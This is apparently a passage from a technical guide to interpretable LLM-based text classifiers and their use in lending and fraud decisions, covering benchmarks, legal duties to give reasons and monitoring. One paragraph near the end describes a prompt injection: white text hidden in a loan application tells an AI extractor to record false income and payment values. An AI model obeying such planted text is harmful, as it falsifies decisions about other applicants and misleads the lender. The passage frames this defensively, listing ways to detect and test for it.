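The factors often restate the labels. One task was to choose which of six labels described how two events in a news story relate in time. In one run, the winning question offered six answers, each a label reworded in plainer language. A regression with 42 weights then turned the six probabilities into a final label. Rewording the options and fitting the regression raised the score from 54.4 to 62.4, but the result is a calibrated version of direct LLM judgment. Its weights show which of Jev's answers to discount, but not what in the article determined the label.

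On six of the 13 configurations, the winning questions in that run also included eight labelled training texts similar to the one Jev was judging. A caseworker checking such an answer would have to consider whether eight other examples would have changed it. On the seven configurations without examples, the median gap closed was 57%, compared with 75% for all 13 in the same run. The two medians cover different sets of tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure what the examples contributed.

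The 72% is therefore best read as what a small regression on an LLM's answers can achieve when the factors don't have to be narrow and checkable. A list that passed the tests for good factors would probably score lower. How much lower is an open question, but for high-stakes uses that score matters more than the 72%.

The study suggests that trained classifiers learn labeling conventions that a prompt leaves out. In a dataset of hateful posts, annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups, whether or not the posts call for violence. Jev gave that label to 85 test posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. Šuppa and Kopčan blamed such unstated conventions for 18 of the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short.

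However, stating the conventions helped only a little. Adding the sentences about conventions from the optimised questions to the original ones raised the calibrated score by 2.5 points, while using the complete optimised questions raised it by 14.4. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as the worked examples, sharper wording or the regression.

The agency's labels may also reflect how investigators keep records. Perhaps they record a fraud as confirmed only when a bank has supplied its records. A neural network would learn this convention from the old reports without anyone knowing. A linear model can learn it only through a factor such as "the writer paid by bank transfer", and someone might notice the odd size of that factor's coefficient and ask why.

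### Large sets of labels

The zero-shot prompt scored below the published method on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels. One task was to label medical device reports with codes for device faults and injuries, chosen from a list of 1,154. Jev scored 32.9 and the trained classifier scored 54.0. Many such codes are hard to interpret from their names alone, but a trained classifier learns them from examples. Šuppa and Kopčan ran the question search only on datasets with at most 40 labels, so better questions might still help.

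With twenty factors and 1,154 labels, a linear model would have about 24,000 coefficients, counting the intercepts, which is more than anyone would read.

### Sixty-two factors against an embedding

Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) used ordinary, nameable factors in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*. Llama 2, an open LLM from 2023, read the abstracts of scientific articles and rated their rigour, novelty, accessibility, replicability and grammar. It also marked which of 41 disciplines and 16 types of research each article belonged to, for a total of 62 factors. The two tasks were to predict whether an article on coronaviruses had an above-median citation rate and to predict the grade, from 1 to 5, that a Czech expert panel had given an article.

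The comparison was with SciBERT, an encoder for scientific text that represents each abstract as 768 numbers.

| Inputs | Citations, accuracy | Expert grade, accuracy | Expert grade, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 LLM factors | 59.7% | 35.5% | 1.11 grades |
| Word weights | 62.5% | 34.3% | 1.07 |
| LLM factors and word weights | 65.3% | 39.3% | 1.07 |
| SciBERT embedding | 62.5% | 40.8% | 0.85 |
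| Guessing | 50.2% | 18.0% | 1.62 |

Balek and colleagues generously call the performance of the LLM factors "similar" to SciBERT's in the abstract of the version published in 2025. The factors were less accurate on both tasks, by 2.8 and 5.3 percentage points. With 600 and 400 test articles, chance could explain either difference in accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain why the factors' average error was a quarter of a grade larger.

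The classifier trained on the factors used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and had done better than logistic regression in earlier trials. So the experiment shows how much information the 62 named factors carry, but a linear model would probably have performed somewhat worse with them.

One of the factors also shows how a sensible name can make leakage hard to notice. The LLM's "grammar" rating correlated only weakly (0.14) with the output of a standard grammar checker. Yet the rating had a correlation of 0.22 with the experts' grades, while the checker's output had none. Balek and colleagues take this as evidence that LLM factors capture something relevant. They may well be right, but the rating may be capturing a general impression of quality, in which case telling writers to fix their grammar would be poor advice.

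On three further datasets, GPT-4o chose the factors and a smaller version of it extracted them. Bank customers' messages fall into 77 categories, and the factors identified the right one 59% of the time, compared with 77% for word weights. In a set of forum posts, the factors detected 54% of the hate speech and word weights only 14%, but the factors also produced many more false alarms. On food recalls, the factors scored 93% and word weights 91%. One of the most predictive factors there was "hazard type", which was the LLM's attempt to predict the label itself.

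### Logistic regression on numbers without names

Buckmann and Hill (2024), in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, tested how well a linear model classifies text when its inputs don't have to be interpretable. They put each sentence in a short prompt, such as a question about whether a tweet is ironic, and ran it through a small version of Llama 2 on their own hardware. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty to the 4,096 numbers from the model's final layer, rather than using its reply.

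Across 17 tasks with two to four classes, average accuracy rose quickly with the first labels and then levelled off:

| Training labels | 10 | 30 | 100 | 250 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 69% | 75% | 80% | 82% | 83% |

GPT-4 averaged 77% without any labels, and the regression eventually beat it on 13 of the 17 tasks. That comparison dates from late 2023, and both models are now long out of date. But an organisation still has to label some texts to find out whether a large LLM is accurate enough for its task, and those labels may already be enough to train the regression.

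In the 2025 version, *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill say that the method also gives stable and interpretable explanations of which words and phrases in a sentence mattered. These explanations can reveal that a classifier depends on an irrelevant word, but they don't give the agency a policy that someone could approve in advance. A caseworker also can't correct the individual numbers in an embedding.

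### Learned rulebooks

EXTC, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, tries to combine written rules with the accuracy of fine-tuning (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*).

The first stage learns the rulebook from 180 labelled texts and 400 validation texts. Each rule has a trigger, a list of exceptions and some examples, and an LLM decides separately for each rule whether it applies. When a rule applies to the wrong text, an LLM writes an exception. When no rule catches a text that needed one, an LLM writes a new rule. The program then picks at most eight rules from all those written so far, by maximising

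$$\text{macro-F1} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of rules}}{\text{number of validation texts}}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and 400 validation texts, a rule is kept only if it raises macro-F1 by more than 0.0025. The penalty acts similarly to the lasso's. The rulebook for predicting hospital readmission has four rules.

In the second stage, a large LLM reads the rulebook and writes out its reasoning for each training text. A small LLM with 4 billion weights, the *student*, learns to imitate the reasoning that led to correct labels. In the third stage, reinforcement learning rewards the student for correct labels, and the student trains more on cases the large LLM got wrong.

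| Method | Readmission | Contract clauses | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt with reasoning | 0.517 | 0.743 | 0.789 |
| Rulebook alone | 0.597 | 0.790 | 0.795 |
| Fine-tuning on labels only | 0.630 | 0.847 | 0.825 |
| Student after imitation | 0.620 | 0.817 | 0.821 |
| Student after all three stages | 0.652 | 0.851 | 0.825 |

On readmission, EXTC raised macro-F1 from 0.517 with a plain prompt to 0.652, but fine-tuning the same small LLM on the labels alone achieved most of that gain, reaching 0.630. On the other two tasks, EXTC and label-only fine-tuning scored nearly the same. Zhou and colleagues tested the improvement over the prompt for statistical significance but not the improvement over fine-tuning, and each figure comes from a single training run. EXTC seems to provide written reasons without reducing accuracy, which would be useful if the reasons were reliable.

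One of its rules predicts readmission for patients with cancer or a transplant, but only if the disease is unstable or under intensive treatment. In a test case, a patient with suspicious spots on the liver went home to wait for biopsy results. The zero-shot prompt predicted readmission because of the suspected cancer. The student correctly predicted that the patient would not be readmitted within 30 days, because there was no confirmed cancer and no treatment under way.

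That rule has five exceptions, and deciding whether it applies takes nearly as much judgment as deciding the case. The rulebook also predicts readmission only when at least one rule fully applies, even if three rules nearly apply. A linear model handles three weak warning signs better because it can add them up. The rules' names can also mislead. A rule for *rejecting* papers is titled "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique", which describes its exceptions.

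A more serious problem is that the final classifier, the student, doesn't use the rulebook. Its labels match the rulebook's on 85% to 90% of test texts. On readmission they differ for 12.9% of patients. The student is right in about two-thirds of those cases, but the rulebook can't explain its decisions there. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies almost word for word. The student also produces written reasoning for every case, but this generated text may not describe how the model reached its answer. If a hospital edits a rule, the student's predictions won't change until someone retrains it.

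A hospital that wanted the rules to decide could stop after the first stage and accept 0.597.

### What each method costs and offers

The table lists these results. The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so only the four that give a share of the gap closed can be ranked against one another. Costs depend heavily on the length of the texts. The label counts include validation data where a study reports it.

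| Method | Accuracy | Labels | Cost per 1,000 texts | Explanation | Correcting a single case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated prompt | 23% of gap | 400 | About $0.05 | None built in | Override the label |
| Optimised questions and regression | 72% of gap | 876–1,500 | $0.02–0.19 | LLM answers with weights, some of which restate the label | Change an answer and redo the sum |
| Named LLM factors | 3 to 8 points below an embedding | 1,600–2,400 | $0.21–0.36 | Named factors | Change a factor and rerun the model |
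| Regression on embeddings | 80% correct on average | 100 | Own hardware | Influential words | Override the label |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% of gap | 876–1,500 | Own hardware | Influential words | Override the label |
| LoRA on a 27-billion-weight LLM | 97% of gap | 876–1,500 | Own hardware | None built in | Override the label |
| Fine-tuned 4-billion-weight LLM | 0.630 on readmission | 9,000 | $0.16 | Influential words | Override the label |
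| EXTC | 0.652 on readmission | 9,000 | $0.26 | Written reasoning and an approximate rulebook | Override the label |

These running costs are too small to decide which classifier an agency should use if it spends £200 on an investigation. Building the classifier also costs little. A question search cost a median of $1.66 and took 11 minutes. Training an encoder took about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and LoRA took about an hour on a data-centre card. For the readmission task, EXTC needed roughly $50 of LLM calls and six hours on four data-centre cards. The labels and the staff time needed to check the factors are likely to cost far more than any of this.

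Extracting factors can take weeks on old hardware. Balek and colleagues put one question in each prompt, so they needed 310,000 prompts to extract 62 factors from 5,000 abstracts. At the speed they measured on a gaming graphics card, this would take about three weeks.

Jev is a paid service, so using it means sending every report to an outside company that may change the model later. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent identical requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed. An agency with confidential reports could run Clef, an open model with the same kind of interface, on its own machines. Clef scored a median of only 0.3 points lower than Jev when given the questions written for Jev and a refitted regression.

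### How the choice changes with more labels

Fitting weights and fine-tuning both require labels, but a few dozen can be enough to train a useful regression on embeddings.

Factor models can also work with few labels if the questions have already been chosen. When Šuppa and Kopčan kept the optimised questions and refitted the regression on 100 labels instead of 400, the median gap closed fell only from 75% to 61%. The search for those questions had used all 500 training labels and the validation set, so an agency starting from scratch with 100 labels would not get this result. The test is closer to the case of an agency that borrows a tested list of questions from a colleague abroad and only has to fit the weights to its own data.

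With around 1,000 labels, the regression and the fine-tuned encoder perform about equally well, and LoRA performs better than both. Because frauds are rare, the agency would need more than 1,000 labeled reports for the three methods to compare this way.

With many thousands of labels, the neural classifiers should clearly outperform the sparse ones. A logistic regression on 20 factors has only 21 numbers to estimate, and once these are estimated well, more reports barely change its predictions. A network can keep learning finer distinctions. On the task about implied meaning, the optimised questions scored 81.8 and both kinds of fine-tuning scored 85.9 with 500 training labels. The published classifier, which used the full training set, scored 92.4.

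More labels can still improve a factor model if they are used to find new factors or add other inputs. Balek and colleagues raised accuracy on the citation task from 59.7% to 65.3% by combining the 62 factors with word weights, which was better than the SciBERT embedding. This adds a large number of inputs to the model, most of them single words, although a lasso could cut these down to a few that a person can inspect.

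An agency that prefers the linear model should still train a neural classifier to measure how much performance it gives up. The fairest comparison counts the frauds among each model's top-ranked reports, up to the number its staff can investigate. Suppose staff can investigate 200 reports a month, and the network's top 200 contain 60 frauds while the linear model's contain 56. The agency then has to decide whether being able to read the weights is worth catching four fewer frauds a month.

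## Using the classifier in decisions about people

A person who is refused a loan may have a legal right to know why. A readable model helps only if the organisation can turn the model's weights into true and specific reasons. The organisation also has to notice when the model stops working.

### What the law asks for

In the United States, Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that refuses credit must either state its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

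The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, applies this to scoring systems. The reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender can name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it affected the score.

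A linear model on named factors suits these rules because the lender can calculate which factors lowered a score. An LLM that refuses the loan directly can also write four reasons, but they may not be the factors that led to the refusal.

In May 2025, the Bureau withdrew its guidance on applying this duty to complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty itself remains. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) rewrote other parts of the regulation but did not change § 1002.9.

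Colorado goes further from 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks there will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

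In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

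Giving someone the formula doesn't satisfy the court. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations of automated credit* notes that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the company must explain any discrepancy between the actual profile and the one it gave the customer. A table of coefficients can therefore help a company prepare the explanation required in the EU, but it isn't enough by itself. The company probably also has to explain how the language model extracted the factors, since "regular income: no" doesn't show how the model arrived at "no". Quoting the passage the model relied on would help.

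Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers many of the uses the Act classes as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so an organisation should check which date applies.

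### From contributions to stated reasons

Suppose a lender uses a language model to extract factors from an applicant's bank statements and covering letter. A logistic regression on those factors, with an intercept of 0.4, predicts repayment, and the lender approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying (log-odds of 1.39). One applicant's factors contribute −1.0 and 0.6, so her log-odds are 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 0. That is a 50% chance, so the lender refuses her.

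| Factor | Coefficient | Her value | Her contribution | Shortfall, applicants near the pass mark | Shortfall, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular income | +1.5 | No | 0 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| Missed a payment this year | −1.0 | Yes | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Budget covers the repayments | +1.1 | No | 0 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Over a year in the same job | +0.6 | Yes | +0.6 | None | None |

In its commentary, the CFPB accepts two methods of choosing reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average, taken either among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or among all applicants. If 60% of applicants near the pass mark have a regular income, their average contribution from that factor is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90. Hers is 0, so her shortfall is 0.90.

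Income is the first reason under both methods, but the second reason differs. Giving all three reasons avoids this problem. Sorting by raw contribution would wrongly leave out the applicant's income, which hurt her application most, because only the missed payment has a negative contribution.

Some factors make poor reasons for refusal under any method. A column for the LLM's overall impression may improve accuracy, but telling an applicant that "the overall impression was unfavourable" is hardly more specific than saying she failed to reach a qualifying score. A column for "not stated" is a problem because, under the commentary, a lender can't give missing information as the reason for refusal when the application still contains enough information for a decision. A lender whose model penalises gaps would do better to ask for the information first.

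Label leakage can also make a stated reason false. If the extractor bases its "budget covers the repayments" label partly on how well the letter is written, a notice citing that factor doesn't accurately describe what the system scored.

### When a factor value is wrong

Suppose the applicant's income is regular, but her employer changed its name in March and the extractor mistook her pay for income from two short jobs. The reason given in the notice correctly explains the model's score, but it is untrue of her.

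If a reviewer changes the value to "yes", the score rises by 1.5, the applicant's predicted chance of repayment rises to 82%, and the lender approves the loan. Correcting only the missed payment would give 73%, and correcting only the budget would give 75%. A program can try these changes before the lender sends a refusal and show the reviewer which values to check first. The same calculation shows the applicant what would have changed the result, which is useful in Europe.

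Like the people who write reference codes, the reviewer should decide the value from the documents before seeing how it affects the result. The lender should store the old value, the new value and the passage that justified the change.

A reviewer who agrees with every factor value but still thinks the decision is wrong should record an override instead of editing a factor to get the score she wants. An override also affects the notice. If the score falls in a grey area and a person then assesses the application and refuses the loan, the commentary requires the notice to give reasons from both the scoring and the assessment.

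Checking only refusals will miss the errors that helped applicants and distort the estimate of how often the extractor is wrong, so the lender needs to check a random sample of approvals too. People may not use an edit button even if they are offered one, as Bogani and colleagues found.

### Changing policy through the weights

An organisation may also want to change its criteria, for example to treat fraud more strictly. It can do this in a sparse linear classifier by editing the weight on fraud, whereas a fine-tuned classifier usually has to be retrained on relabelled data.

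SafetyAnalyst, a system first released in 2024, was built around this idea. It decides whether a chatbot should answer a user's request. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, describe how an LLM lists everyone whom the answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It labels each effect with a likelihood, an extent and whether it is immediate. The harmfulness score is

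$$H=\sum_{\text{effects}}\gamma\,W_{\text{action}}\,W_{\text{likelihood}}\,W_{\text{extent}}\,W_{\text{immediacy}}$$

Each $W$ is a weight for the effect's category, and $\gamma$ discounts benefits and delayed effects. Benefits count as negative, and a score above zero means "unsafe". The 28 parameters include 16 weights for kinds of harmful action, such as deception or privacy violations. The researchers fitted them to 500 labelled requests, with no sparsity penalty. The model isn't strictly linear, because the score is a sum of products of weights.

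In the researchers' example, the request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" scored −0.05, just on the safe side. The three largest harms were all forms of deception and together added 0.35 to the score. Raising the weight on deception by 20% would therefore add at least 0.07 and classify the request as unsafe, which a service for vulnerable people might want. The researchers also suggest raising the weight on financial loss, but the published formula has no such weight because its categories describe actions, not effects.

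The results below are F1 scores, multiplied by 100. WildGuard is a fine-tuned classifier, and GPT-4 judged the requests directly.

| Test set | Requests | SafetyAnalyst | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| HarmBench | 159 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 100 |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 960 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 796 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
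| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 75.4 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| Weighted average | | 81.2 | 71.7 | 81.6 |

SafetyAnalyst's lead over WildGuard comes almost entirely from SORRY-Bench, which supplies 55% of the requests. WildGuardTest is the only one of these benchmarks with both safe and unsafe requests. On the others, a program that called every request unsafe would score 100. On WildGuardTest, where false alarms lower the score, SafetyAnalyst did slightly worse than both rivals. All of these models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

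The explanations were also harder to read than one would expect from a classifier with only 28 weights. Multiplying the average counts gives roughly 400 effects for a harmful request, far more than a reviewer could check. When 126 people rated samples of the extracted material, they found only 54% of SafetyAnalyst's harmful effects and 56% of its beneficial ones plausible. The system took 6.1 seconds per request, compared with 0.2 seconds for WildGuard.

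Most of the detail added little. When Li and colleagues shuffled the extent labels, the score on plain WildGuardTest requests fell only from 90.9 to 90.7, while shuffling the likelihoods lowered it to 82.0. A much shorter list of properties might have worked nearly as well.

Editing the weights wouldn't have fixed every mistake. SafetyAnalyst failed on a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies, because it never listed the physical harm to the babies.

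Before changing a weight, an organisation can rescore its stored cases without any new LLM calls to see how many decisions would change, and for whom. If the model outputs a probability, it will need recalibrating after the change, because a weight chosen for policy reasons no longer reflects how often the outcome occurs.

### What goes wrong after launch

A factor can act as a proxy for a protected trait, such as race or sex, without anyone intending it. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records could act as such proxies in lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

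US law on this is unsettled. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a neutral factor could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. The CFPB's 2026 rule removed that test and prohibits proxies only if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on protected traits. The change took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (Husch Blackwell, 2026). Two organisations sued over the rule in October, according to a press release from a group that represents them, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Fourteen state attorneys general, including that of Massachusetts, maintain in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that protections against unjustified effects remain enforceable.

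A linear model makes proxies easier to trace, because the gap between two groups' average scores splits exactly into one part per factor:

$$\bar z_A-\bar z_B=\sum_j b_j(\bar x_{jA}-\bar x_{jB})$$

Suppose the extractor finds that 70% of group A and 40% of group B have been in the same job for over a year. With a coefficient of 0.6, this factor contributes 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the gap between the groups' average scores. If human coders read the same files and find 70% and 55%, extraction errors account for half of the 0.18. The lender can fix those errors, then refit the model without the factor to see how much accuracy drops.

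Giving people the reasons for a decision also teaches them what to write. If word spreads that the consumer agency investigates gift card scams first, more reports will mention gift cards, including some that have nothing to do with them. The share of frauds among the reports that mention gift cards will then fall, which would not happen if gift card scams had really increased. Using factors that the writer has to support with evidence, such as a receipt for the gift card, is a better response than hiding reasons that people have a right to know.

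**Instructions to the extractor.** An applicant could hide an instruction in white text, telling any AI reader to record a regular income and no missed payments. Restricting the extractor to a fixed list of answers limits the damage because it can't return "approve", but it can still return false values that lead to approval. Warning signs include quotations that don't support the extracted values and a set of values that is implausibly perfect. The organisation can add similar instructions to test documents and count how many values change. A person should review any passage that appears to address the extractor.

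The weights are fitted to the factor values that one version of the LLM extracts, so a new version can change applicants' scores. Suppose an update makes the LLM stricter about late payments, so that it marks "missed a payment" for 30% of applicants instead of 20%. Each newly marked applicant loses 1.0 from her score although nothing about her has changed. The organisation should keep the old version running until it has compared both on the same stored texts. If the values differ much, it has to refit the weights and choose the threshold again. A hosted model may change without notice, so the comparison is worth repeating from time to time.

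### What to monitor

The monthly and quarterly intervals below are reasonable starting points for a busy service.

| Quantity | How often | What a change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes", "no" and "not stated" for each factor | Weekly | New kinds of case, gaming or a changed extractor |
| Factor values on 500 stored texts | Monthly and before updates | A changed extractor |
| Sensitivity and specificity against new reference codes, by group | Quarterly | Worse or less even extraction |
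| Observed outcomes in each score band | Quarterly | Lost calibration |
| Observed outcomes when each factor is present | Quarterly | Gaming, or a factor that has lost its meaning |
| Average score and approval rate by group | Monthly | A proxy or uneven errors |
| Values corrected and decisions reversed by reviewers | Monthly | Extraction errors, or reviewers who have stopped checking |
| Quotations with no match in the text | Weekly | Extraction faults or tampering |

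The extractor's answers on new texts can shift because the extractor has changed or because the texts are different. Rerunning it on the stored texts distinguishes the two, since its answers on those texts will change only if the extractor has changed.

The CFPB's commentary requires periodic revalidation of scoring systems that use age as a factor. It suggests checking the delinquency rate in each score band, or comparing recent applicants with those used to validate the system. A common measure for the second check is the *population stability index*:

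$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i(a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of the original applicants in score band $i$, and $a_i$ is the share of recent ones. If the shares in the low, middle and high bands go from 20%, 50% and 30% to 30%, 50% and 20%, the index is 0.08. Lenders often treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift. The index measures only how much the distribution of scores has changed, not whether the model still predicts well.

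Outcomes are harder to track because the decision affects which ones the organisation sees. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the consumer agency can't confirm frauds it doesn't investigate. The agency should therefore investigate a small random sample of its low-scoring reports. Without one, it can't estimate how many frauds the classifier misses.

### Saving money with a staged design

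Extracting factors with an LLM costs little for a few thousand reports but a lot for millions of chatbot replies. A cheaper model can first screen out the texts that almost certainly don't need attention, so that the LLM reads only the rest.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues tested this at Microsoft in November 2026 to find chatbot replies that might contribute to psychological harm over time (*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, 2026). Their eight "risk factors" include claiming to have emotions, encouraging users to replace human relationships and promising to agree with the user whatever happens. These factors are the labels to predict, not inputs to a linear model.

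For each label, an L2-penalised logistic regression took an embedding of 3,072 unnamed numbers as input. The researchers set its threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of positive cases in the development data. An LLM judge then examined only the replies that passed this threshold, and the system flagged a reply if the judge also marked it positive. The table gives averages over the eight labels, measured against one person's codes.

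| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | LLM-judge calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model alone | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 100% |
| LLM judge alone | 0.801 | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0% |
| Linear model, then LLM judge | 0.860 | 0.761 | 0.791 | 73% |

The staged design had the best precision and lost little recall. The F1 differences are small, and some labels had few positive cases, so the evidence for the reduction in judge calls is stronger than the evidence for the ranking by F1. The reduction is larger when positive cases are rare. On 10,066 replies from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the design avoided 97.1% of judge calls. Judging every reply on every label three times, as the researchers did, would take about 242,000 calls, and screening reduces that to about 7,000.

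On WildChat, the staged design flagged 1.5% of replies, while the LLM judge alone flagged only 0.4%. This is puzzling because the staged design can flag a reply only when the judge agrees. Randomness in the judge's answers seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The first stage can also miss cases in kinds of text it wasn't trained on. The training data excluded role-play, and the LLM judge flagged far more claims of having a body than the linear models did in conversations with the companion chatbot Replika. Many of these flags came from stage directions describing physical actions. It isn't clear whether the linear models missed real cases or the judge mistook fiction for real claims. Akpinar and colleagues also warn against using these flags to judge individual users, since a flagged reply isn't evidence that anyone came to harm.

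A staged design can again make it hard for a lender to give reasons for refusing an applicant. The CFPB's commentary requires the reasons to come from the part of the system that the applicant failed. If that part is a model on embeddings, the lender has to find the reasons in 3,072 unnamed numbers. The embedding model should therefore be able to approve an application or pass it to the next stage, but not refuse it.

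The consumer agency can use the screening stage to set reports aside, as long as it keeps checking some of them. Suppose it sets aside 9,000 of 10,000 reports and investigates 300 of those at random. If it finds no fraud, the true rate among the 9,000 could still be about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about 90 missed frauds.
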